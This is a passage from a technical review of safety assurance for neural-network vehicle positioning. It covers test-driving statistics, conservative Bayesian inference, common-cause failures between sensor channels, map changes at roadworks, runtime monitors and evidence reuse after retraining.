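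Werling and colleagues give a smaller example with illustrative figures. A test of lane estimation covers 2,000 hours of real traffic without a failure. They add one to the number of failures and divide by the time, which gives an average estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. The 95 per cent limit for the same record is three times as high.

Even a large mileage falls far short of 300 million hours. A driverless fleet that had covered 270 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour would have driven for 10.8 million hours, less than 4 per cent of the total. If the cars had never reported a misleading position in that time, the limit would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Crash statistics for the same miles would not support this limit, because they would omit a car whose reported position was 1.10 metres off but which hit nothing.

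Butler and Finelli made the original argument more than 30 years ago, using a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also rejected reliability growth models, which might tempt a team that retrains its network after every failure as a shortcut. These models extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as developers remove bugs. For one real program, such a model predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a low enough failure rate, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

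Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993, and in their 2022 letter they still hold that nobody can demonstrate such extreme reliability before a system enters service. But they object to giving up statistics for more modest targets. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed at most one failure per 1,000 demands, because a separate hard-wired system backed it up, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. A few thousand hours of well-chosen driving could demonstrate that the freeway network meets a target of that order.

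### What other evidence can add

An assessor rarely starts from nothing. The developers may have followed ISO/PAS 8800, or built a similar network that performed well. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use a cautious way to count such evidence, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence $a$ that the failure rate is at or below an ambitious target $\lambda_0$. Many sets of beliefs fit this statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the product. For $T$ failure-free hours, the resulting confidence that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$ is

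$$\frac{a\,e^{-\lambda_0 T}}{a\,e^{-\lambda_0 T} + (1-a)\,e^{-\lambda T}}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 10⁻⁸ per hour and $\lambda_0$ is 10⁻¹⁰. An assessor who is 50 per cent confident beforehand needs about 300 million hours of test driving to reach 95 per cent. One who starts at 90 per cent needs 75 million, and one who starts at 95 per cent needs none. Strong prior evidence can therefore replace test driving, but the safety claim then depends on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini accept good development practice as part of such an argument, provided somebody can estimate how often it has produced the required reliability. Neural networks in positioning have no long record from which to estimate this.

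Simulation can increase the amount of testing. In the example of the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues base the simulated encounters on sensor performance measured in 1,000 re-enactments on a test track. If the freeway network's developers also simulate the camera images, 300 million failure-free hours bound the failure rate only in the simulator. To apply that bound to the road, they would have to show that the network responds to simulated glare as it does to real glare.

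Developers can also replay recorded drives on many computers at once, much faster than real time. This saves a lot of work when they compare two versions of a network. But someone still has to record each drive once, along with the vehicle's true positions, and replaying it again adds no new roads or weather.

Counting a monitor towards the safety target reduces the required testing the most. If the monitor misses at most one dangerous error in 10,000, the network may produce one every 10,000 hours. Demonstrating both rates then takes about 30,000 failure-free hours for the network and 30,000 successful trials of the monitor, which could be done with 100 test cars and a good fault-injection rig. As with the lane guard, though, testing the two parts separately cannot establish that the monitor performs this well when the network actually fails.

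### How much detail a failure record needs

Salako and Muhammad mainly examine what an assessor can conclude from incomplete records. They consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a coarse log may record only that it failed. They prove four theorems, for assessors who do or do not know the type of failure and who have stronger or weaker prior evidence, and apply them to invented scenarios.

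In the main scenario, the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions. The monitor then runs without failure until the assessor is 95 per cent confident in a slightly higher limit. If no failures occur, the number of decisions needed to reach that confidence does not depend on the type of failure.

If the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions, the assessor's confidence drops. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs roughly 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, while one with a coarse log seems to need about a thousandth as many. At ten decisions per second, the first would take some 280 million hours and the second less than a million.

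The coarse log leads to the more optimistic result, even though both assessors assume the worst that their evidence allows, because a good monitor might fail almost exclusively in one way. For example, it might occasionally intervene needlessly but hardly ever miss a danger. A missed danger would then be very unlikely if the monitor were good, so observing one would be strong evidence that it isn't. An entry marked only "failure" would be weaker evidence, because it could be a needless intervention.

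The figure of 10¹³ also assumes evidence that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two types together, a good monitor might never miss a danger. In that case, no number of correct decisions can restore the confidence lost after a single missed danger. If the logs don't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

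They also tested the assumption that decisions are independent. In an example with no failures, they allowed for some doubt about independence by letting each outcome depend on the previous one. Confidence first rose with the length of the failure-free run and later fell towards zero, because a very long run can also mean that conditions stayed easy. A million failure-free hours for the freeway car would be such a run if they were all on dry roads in daylight.

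The results come from theorems and synthetic numbers, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert failures per decision into hazards per hour, so the size of the effect in a real fleet is unknown. The remedy is more detailed logging, which takes little effort. If the freeway car's log records only "position error above 0.72 metres", an assessor cannot tell a harmless error with a timely alert from a misleading position. During test drives, the log should also hold the true error, the protection level, whether an alert was active, the light and road conditions, and the software version. Failures are easier to establish for positioning than for the monitor in the study, because a reference receiver measures the position error whatever the car does next. When that monitor intervenes, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

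## Do redundant positioning channels fail independently?

The first and third views both rely on multiplying failure probabilities. In the first, a monitor that misses one dangerous error in 10,000 raises the network's allowable failure rate to a level that can be tested. In the third, the residual test treats the probability of a double fault as the product of two single-fault probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if a failure in one channel does not make a failure in the other more likely.

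### What a small shared fraction does

Suppose the freeway car's camera channel gives a dangerously wrong position with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour without noticing it, and the satellite channel does the same. If the failures are independent, the probability that both occur within the same one-hour window is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, which is the car's target. Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures has a cause that affects both. With $p$ as the failure probability of one channel, the joint probability is

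$$P_{both} \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

At 1 per cent, the joint rate is a hundred times the target, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes. Making each channel ten times more reliable reduces the independent term by a factor of 100 but the shared term by only a factor of ten. Adding a third channel does not protect against a cause that affects all three.

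The same result can arise without a single event disabling both channels. Suppose each channel fails only during the most difficult 1 per cent of driving hours, with a probability of 10⁻² per hour. Its average failure probability over all driving hours is still 10⁻⁴ per hour. Even if the channels fail independently during the difficult hours, the average probability that both fail in the same hour is 0.01 × 10⁻² × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁶.

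Some joint failures are harmless because the channels err in opposite directions, and comparing them reveals the errors. This often happens when channels fail together by chance, but an outdated map tends to shift every channel the same way. The table therefore understates how much shared causes matter.

### Beta factors and dependent failure analysis

In IEC 61508, the beta factor ($\beta$) is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from common causes. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, traces it to the nuclear industry of 1974. Engineers who lack failure data answer 37 checklist questions about eight kinds of defence, then use the standard to convert their score into a value for $\beta$. A related checklist, O'Reilly's *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria*, includes typical questions, such as whether the channels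 are on separate circuit boards, whether they use different technologies, and whether separate people developed them from separate requirements without communicating.

The best possible score on the IEC 61508 checklist gives a $\beta$ of 1 per cent for sensors, so the checklist cannot justify a joint rate of 10⁻⁸ for two sensor channels that each fail at 10⁻⁴, however carefully engineers separate them.

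It also has a narrow scope. IEC (2010) describes the method as covering hardware-related common cause failures, so a good score for cables and circuit boards provides no evidence about whether two networks will both make errors in low sun. Govardhan Rao considers the estimates often too conservative, but points out that the checklist predates technologies such as AI. The checklist concentrates on design, whereas most common-cause failures in historical railway data came from operation. Cars have operational causes too, such as a workshop recalibrating two sensors against the same misplaced target.

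ISO 26262 instead requires a dependent failure analysis, which is qualitative and produces no $\beta$. Engineers look for common-cause failures and for cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another's. They examine shared power supplies and processors, shared input data, environmental influences such as heat and vibration, components of the same type, and common development tools or mistakes. For each plausible coupling, they must either show that it cannot make both elements fail or add a measure against it. ASIL decomposition depends on the result of this analysis.

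Low sun again falls outside the strict scope, because the networks have no fault. Werling and colleagues therefore add a "dependent performance analysis", in which they graph the factors that affect each channel and estimate the channels' failure rates for each state of a shared factor. They keep even a weak factor in the graph if it affects several channels. For the car that fails only in difficult hours, this method would give the correct 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁸. They mention beta-factor models as an alternative, but find the dependence hard to estimate from so few failures. Their own method works only if engineers already suspect which factor the channels share.

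### What positioning channels have in common

The most obvious shared cause of failure is the map. According to Saleh and colleagues, cameras, radars and lidars can all use high-definition maps. *Pole-based Vehicle Localization with Vector Maps* (2024), for example, matches poles detected by cameras and by lidar to a vector map. If the survey placed the poles correctly but a lane line half a metre off, the camera, lidar and satellite channels would all agree, and the car would still drive half a metre off centre. *Error Decomposition for Hybrid Localization Systems* (2024) also warns that map offsets and incorrect calibration can produce mutually consistent results.

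Shared training data and labels create a similar problem. If annotators marked old roadworks lines as valid lane lines, two networks trained on those images could both learn to follow them.

The surroundings can also impair different sensors at the same time. In an urban canyon, buildings disturb the satellite signals, while deep shadows and dense traffic obscure lane markings. On a freeway, a truck in the next lane can hide a lane marking from the camera and some of the satellites from the receiver. *Satellite Navigation for the Age of Autonomy* (2020) notes that large vehicles can also block the lidar's view of the mapped surroundings.

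Timing and calibration faults arise before the software combines the measurements. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a calibration fault can shift measurements while each sensor still appears healthy. If a camera and a lidar share a roof bracket that bends by 1 degree, a marking 30 metres ahead shifts by 0.52 metres in both. A timing fault mainly causes position errors in the direction of travel. If a shared clock makes all measurements appear 50 milliseconds newer than they are, every channel places a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour 1.8 metres behind its true position.

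Finally, a filter can pass one channel's error to another. If a reflected satellite signal has moved the filter's estimate by one lane, the camera and lidar both start their search from that estimate and may match the neighbouring lane's markings, so that all three channels agree on the wrong lane.

### Programs from independent teams

The classic test of independence concerns conventional software. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson had students at two US universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). After each version had passed 200 random tests, they ran all 27 on a million more and compared the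 results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, when independence would predict about 126. Eight versions failed together in two of the tests.

Averaged over all pairs, two versions failed together in 13 tests per million, compared with 702 failures per million for a single version. Adding a second version thus reduced failures by a factor of about 54, whereas independence would have given a factor of about 1,900. Some pairs were far worse than the average. One version failed 323 times, and a version from the other university failed on all of those tests. Independence would predict 0.3 joint failures.

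About half of all the faults occurred in more than one version, perhaps because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. For example, several students made the same geometry mistake when testing whether three points lie on a line. They checked for only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. The researchers did not think the specification was to blame.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had already limited the result to one application and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. In it, the researchers concluded that nobody should calculate the benefit of multiple versions by assuming they fail independently, but they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

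Extra versions of a program have since become much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions written by language models. These versions may not fail independently either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often.

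Testing cannot establish whether the channels fail independently at the car's target failure rate. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify independence at extremely low failure rates. To show that the satellite channel fails in at most one in 10,000 of the camera channel's failures, engineers would need to observe about 30,000 camera failures. At 10⁻⁴ camera failures per hour, that would take 300 million hours, as long as testing the combined system directly.

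### Classifiers and networks that read the same signal

Kim's method, in which three classifiers vote on whether each satellite is blocked or visible, provides evidence from positioning itself. The method uses a 3D city model to find the positions where buildings would make the satellite blocked or visible, as labeled, and rules out the rest. Each satellite narrows the region of possible positions, so one wrong label can exclude the true position.

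On a test road in Songdo, South Korea, the three classifiers labelled 80.9, 85.9 and 83.2 per cent of 917 signals correctly. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about four signals. In fact, all three gave the same wrong label to about 60 signals, with more than 70 per cent confidence.

With a single classifier, the estimated region contained the car at 26.0 to 42.5 per cent of the 146 moments tested. Requiring a unanimous vote raised this to 50.7 per cent, and adding a confidence threshold raised it to 61.0 per cent. The region also grew, from at most 59 metres along the street to 109 metres, and a larger region is more likely to contain the car. With the threshold, the software produced a region at every moment, including the 39 per cent when the car was outside it. Four wrong labels could have affected at most four moments.

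The classifiers differed only in their algorithms. They all used the same three features and learned from the same 12,477 samples, labelled using the same city model. One feature compares each measured distance with the distance implied by a position calculated from all the satellites, so a single reflected signal can distort that feature for every satellite and every classifier. The test covered one road and little more than two minutes of data at one sample per second, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other streets.

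Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared more types of model, all trained on the same 2,000 small photographs of everyday objects. The errors of two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of simpler models such as random forests. A very different algorithm can therefore reduce the dependence. But simpler models are usually much less accurate on images, so using one as a second channel would raise many false alerts. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) also found that networks reading the same sensor do not generally have weakly correlated errors. It cautions that the finding does not transfer directly to different sensors.

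### Camera and lidar

The closest evidence for different sensors comes from Martinez, Doubov and colleagues (2020), in *Pit30M*. They recorded 25,000 kilometres of driving in Pittsburgh and trained one network on camera images and another on lidar scans. Each estimates the car's position by finding the most similar earlier recording within 20 metres of the GPS position. In 10,000 test cases, the camera method was within 1 metre in 93.5 per cent and the lidar method in 91.3 per cent.

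Large GPS errors tended to cause large errors in both methods, because the true position could lie outside the search area. This is a simple form of the filter problem. But the two methods' failures, defined as errors above 2 metres, remained highly correlated after the researchers removed every case with a GPS error above 20 metres. The researchers suggest that some joint failures came from places with few distinctive landmarks.

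Both methods relied on GPS, used the same type of network and compared the scene with recordings from earlier drives, so the study does not cleanly isolate the effect of different sensor physics. The sensors also had separate causes of error. Camera errors increased around dawn and dusk, while lidar errors rose sharply when moving objects made up 15 to 20 per cent of the lidar points.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) counted how often a camera detector and a lidar detector missed the same objects, though they studied object detection rather than positioning. Of 187,544 labelled objects, 31.2 per cent were missed by both detectors, compared with 21.3 per cent if the misses had been independent. This is only partly because distant objects are hard for both sensors. Within 10 metres, 5.2 per cent were missed by both, compared with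 an expected 2.9 per cent.

The factor of 1.8 is small compared with the results for programs and classifiers, but it comes from very common failures, which limit how large the factor can be. The camera detector missed 18.7 per cent of the nearby objects overall, so even if it had missed every object the lidar missed, its miss rate on those objects would have been 5.3 times as high. For failures that occur once in 10,000 hours, the factor could reach 10,000. Engineers therefore cannot use the results for nearby objects to estimate how strongly rare failures depend on each other.

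### Which differences between channels help

The claim that channels fail independently has the best support when their sensors rely on different physics. Low sun can blind a camera but has no effect on a satellite receiver. *Satellite Navigation for the Age of Autonomy* adds that lidar matching can be poor on open highways, where there are few distinctive structures but satellite receivers usually have a clear view of the sky. *Developments in Modern GNSS and Its Impact on Autonomous Vehicle Architectures* (2020) proposes satellite positioning as the independent channel for reaching a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. This argument is based on how the sensors work, but the camera and lidar results show that different sensors can still fail together more often than they would by chance. The satellite channel also needs its own filter, and it helps only with errors large enough for it to detect.

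None of these experiments tested separate maps. A second map from a different survey would protect against surveying mistakes, but roadworks would make both maps outdated on the same day. An outdated map doesn't affect a function that detects the painted lines without one, like the lane guard, but glare and worn markings can impair both that function and the camera network.

Training each channel on separate data should remove shared label errors, and the three tracking channels that Werling and colleagues describe use this approach. It is less effective if the networks start from the same pretrained model, because shared foundation models are another source of correlated errors, according to Li, Sarna and Lin. The evidence for changing only the algorithm is weak. Voting improved Kim's results, but unanimous errors were about 15 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

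A safety case can also rely less on redundancy. For a supervised car, Reid and colleagues combine two positioning systems that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour to support a lane function at ASIL B, for which their target is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The second system can then fail in up to one in ten of the first system's failures, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 10 per cent. Engineers could test that claim with about 30 failures of the first system if the second worked every time. The calculation for the driverless car requires a second channel that works in 9,999 of 10,000 such cases.

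## Does the evidence hold when roads, maps or the network change?

Failure rates and independence estimates come from past drives. Since then, roadworks may have moved the lanes, jammers may have become more common, and the supplier may have retrained the network. The third dispute is about whether a car can detect such changes by itself, and how much of the old evidence still applies afterwards.

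### The lane moves by one metre

Suppose roadworks have moved both lane markings 1 metre to the left since the map survey. The freeway car arrives in the middle of the old lane with an accurate starting position, and its cameras show the markings 1 metre further left than the map does. The network cannot represent a changed road, so it treats the difference as an error in the starting position. The outermost of its eleven sideways candidates, 1 metre to the right, lines the markings up with the map, so the network picks it and gives it a high probability.

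This answer is wrong by a metre as a global position but right relative to the painted lane, because the car is 1 metre right of the new centre. A car that relied only on the network would steer left into the middle of the new lane, while one that relied only on the satellite position, which is correct, would stay in the old lane and cross the new line.

The filter combines the two, so the result depends on the expected error of each. The table shows where the car would settle if it ignored alerts. The protection level covers ordinary noise at 5.73 standard deviations, and the residual test raises an alert above 19.5:

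| Expected error, camera / satellite | Distance from new lane centre | Position error on the globe | Protection level | Residual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m / 0.40 m | 0.06 m | 0.94 m | 0.56 m | 5.9, no alert |
| 0.10 m / 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 0.50 m | 0.41 m | 50, alert |
| 0.30 m / 0.10 m | 0.90 m | 0.10 m | 0.54 m | 10, no alert |

The third row is the dangerous one. Worn temporary markings might have led the network to predict a larger uncertainty, so the filter mostly follows the satellites. The car's wheels are about 2 centimetres over the new line, yet its position is accurate to 10 centimetres and the protection level holds. A Stanford diagram would count this as normal operation. It would count the first row, where the car is almost perfectly centred, as hazardously misleading information. (A protection level that also allowed for an undetected fault in either source would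 exceed 0.72 metres in all three rows, but it would do so on unchanged roads too.)

In the second row the alert is useful, but it does not identify the cause. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that prediction errors in general can come from a changed environment, a faulty sensor or an attack. Here both sensors are right and the map is wrong. If the software excluded the camera, the car would return to the old lane.

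A map-age check would probably miss recent roadworks. With a 30-day limit, a map surveyed ten days ago would pass even if roadworks began yesterday. KENOTOM's *ADAS Technology and PNT* (2026), a study for the European Space Agency (ESA), recommends checking that incoming data are fresh and authentic. Such a check can confirm that the car has the latest published map, but not that the road still matches it.

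### How quickly maps become wrong

Even daily map updates leave many errors. If roadworks move the lanes on each kilometre of road once every five years on average, a day-old map is wrong on about one kilometre in 1,800. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour would reach one of these about every 14 hours of driving. The car therefore has to detect most changes itself, and *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the reliable detection of every local change an open problem.

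*RTMap* (2025) describes a network that estimates the car's position and identifies which map elements still exist. On recordings of real road changes, it detected 48.9 per cent of the changed scenes and correctly classified 66.0 per cent of the others as unchanged. An earlier method achieved 40.0 and 68.2 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent on both. If one scene in 1,800 had changed, about one in 1,300 reported changes would be real. Ignoring map elements that seemed outdated still reduced the mean sideways positioning error from 0.16 to 0.13 metres.

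The training data for *RTMap* included deleted and invented map elements but no shifted markings, because the researchers treated a shift as a deletion plus an addition. That is reasonable for a single line, but when all the markings move together, the images look exactly as they would if the starting position were wrong, and the network learns to correct wrong starting positions. Telling the two cases apart requires either an object that hasn't moved, such as a sign or pole, or an accurate satellite position.

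Shifted lane lines are not rare. They made up most of the changes described in *CleanMAP* (2025), which builds map updates from the recordings of many vehicles. After a change is detected, the map must still be corrected, and *SceneEdited* (2025) warns that noisy or misaligned detections make it hard to add the change while keeping the rest of the map's geometry consistent.

### Checks during the drive

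*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of runtime check. A domain monitor tests whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, using stated limits on conditions such as speed, place and weather. Its rules are usually simple enough for developers to verify and certify. An out-of-distribution detector compares the input with the training data to identify unfamiliar inputs. A model-scope monitor examines the network's internal values or output for signs of an error.

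All three monitors could miss the roadworks. The domain monitor reacts only if the domain excludes roadworks and the car can recognise them. The unfamiliar-input detector may not react because the images show ordinary asphalt and white lines, and the model-scope monitor may not react because it finds no mismatch.

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on an aviation task, finding the runway in an image. Their network made errors on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images, all of runways that were not in its training data. The percentages below are shares of all images:

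| Monitor and what it checks | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain: the aircraft's position and orientation | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar input: brightness, saturation, entropy, edges | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope: values in the network's last layer | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they reject 41 per cent of all images. The errors they catch amount to 9.7 per cent of all images, compared with 8.2 per cent if the same number of images were rejected at random. Among the images that pass all three monitors, the error rate is still 17.7 per cent. The model-scope monitor is the most selective, since 38 per cent of the images it rejects contain errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

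In further tests on artificially corrupted images, the unfamiliar-input detector rejected every image with medium noise, including the 40 per cent that the network would have handled correctly. With a medium frosted blur, it caught only 16 per cent of the network's errors. Whether an image looks unusual is therefore a poor guide to whether the network will get it wrong.

Results from driving are more encouraging, but narrower. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a lidar network for objects it has missed, which are hard to notice because the rest of the car gets no sign of them. On the nuScenes driving data, tracking the network's internal values over several frames identified failures better than using single frames in a comparable monitor. For positioning, *U-ViLAR* (2025) matches camera images to a map, and its predicted uncertainty tended to rise with its actual error. This could help in glare, but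 at the roadworks the images match the map well, so the predicted uncertainty could stay low.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several time frames, because some shifts are sudden and others gradual. Low sun appears within seconds, but lane paint fades over years, and a detector that examines one image at a time could accept every image as it fades. The maker therefore also has to watch for trends across the fleet.

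### The ESA study of positioning across the operating domain

A domain monitor depends on the car's position. KENOTOM points out that cars at Levels 3 and 4 use positioning to determine whether they are inside their approved domain and when they need a fallback. A wrong position can therefore defeat the check. Interference makes this more likely. According to KENOTOM, jammers costing less than 50 euros can disable satellite-based driver assistance, and cheap transmitters of false signals can shift a vehicle's calculated position by tens of metres.

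ESA commissioned a second study of the same subject from the consultancy acitoflux. Gutierrez (2026) reported in August, in *ESA Study Identifies PNT Priorities for Automated Driving*, that the study assessed whether positioning can stay "continuously usable, trustworthy and verifiable" throughout the operational design domain. Säger and colleagues, who carried out the study, screened 331 companies and collected 49 uses of automated driving and driver assistance. They kept the 24 that were not yet fully mature, from motorway lane keeping to firefighting vehicles, and scored the gaps in ten aspects of positioning. A score below 0.5 means the gap is negligible, and a score above 2.5 means it blocks the use.

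The study found the main gaps in availability, robustness and verification rather than in accuracy alone. The average gap was 1.57 for technical performance and 1.86 for the group covering cost, scalability and verification, which was the largest. Both fall in the band for strong constraints, such as a restricted operating domain. Typical problem areas were tunnels, streets between tall buildings, bad weather and places with radio interference.

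Säger and colleagues recommend 15 projects from a list of 53. One would combine satellite-signal data from many vehicles to map places where reception is repeatedly poor, and the map could be used to warn the freeway car before it reaches them. Another would use AI to predict protection levels. The scores are the consultants' ratings, based on research and interviews, so they indicate where the industry needs better evidence but do not measure how often positioning fails. The study does support the point from the roadworks case that a more accurate receiver would not by itself make the position safe to use.

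### When the supplier retrains the network

ISO 26262's change management process requires developers to record every proposed change, analyse its impact on the rest of the safety evidence, decide whether to accept it, and verify the result. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so the impact analysis has to cover everything the network does.

A retrained network can be more accurate on average and still make large errors on images that the old one handled well. Suppose the old network makes large errors on 12 of 10,000 test images and the retrained one on 8. The retrained network may have corrected 10 of the old errors and introduced 6 new ones. If all 6 show markings beside a concrete barrier, every car in the fleet will have trouble at such places. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), on robots that improve themselves, warns that a net gain can hide failures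 on cases that the previous version solved, and recommends carrying the same regression tests from version to version. Developers should therefore compare the two networks image by image and investigate every new large error.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, and that new data can make a model favour common situations and overlook rare but critical ones. Freezing the network's weights avoids both problems while the car is in use, but the roads gradually change and no longer match the training data. The practical compromise is to monitor the frozen network and retrain it offline when its errors increase.

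A good record on the road is hard to use in place of development evidence. ISO 26262 allows field experience to replace some of that evidence for an element through a "proven in use" argument. For ASIL D, the rate of observable safety-related incidents must be below one in a billion hours, with 70 per cent confidence. That requires 1.2 billion hours without an incident, which would take 100,000 cars 40 years if each drove 300 hours a year. The argument applies to a particular version in comparable use, so the old network's record does not automatically count for a new one.

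### How much of the evidence carries over

Retraining does not invalidate everything. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) proposes a systematic review in which each goal and piece of evidence gets one of three labels after a change: still valid, invalid or unknown. For a retrained freeway network with unchanged inference code, the result might be:

| Evidence | Label | Reason |
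|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and alert limit | Valid | The car's task and lane geometry are the same |
| Tests of the inference code | Valid | Only the weights have changed |
| Error rates from test drives | Invalid | They describe the old weights |
| Expected errors supplied to the filter | Invalid | The new network may be overconfident in different conditions |
| Monitor's miss rate when the network fails | Unknown | The new failures may coincide with the monitor's weaknesses |

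The developers can replay the recorded drives to renew the third and fourth items and the calibration errors behind a coverage guarantee, as long as they did not use those drives for retraining. The last item may need new fault-injection tests.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) suggests a way to avoid some of this work. Before retraining, developers calculate a region of possible weights within which the network provably keeps a specified property, such as its performance on an earlier task, and then they keep each update inside that region. This could protect the freeway network's performance in known low-sun cases, but the proof would cover only the properties developers were able to specify.

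Statistical evidence can also count in part. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has driven safely in a city in winter and now has to operate there in summer. Let $X_w$ and $X_s$ be its unknown failure probabilities per scenario in the two seasons. The assessor states a confidence $\varphi$ that summer is no worse:

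$$\Pr(X_s \le X_w) = \varphi$$

The assessor also states how likely each probability is to be below a small reference value. The rest is conservative Bayesian inference, the method Salako and Muhammad use.

In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, and $\varphi$ is 0.9. The claim is that the vehicle fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

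An old scenario therefore counts for about an eighth as much as a new one, even though the software has not changed and the new conditions are easier. The freeway car at the roadworks faces harder conditions, so the assumption behind the calculation fails. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. For a retrained network, the assessor would need to justify a value of $\varphi$ for the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one, and a lower mean error is not enough to do so.
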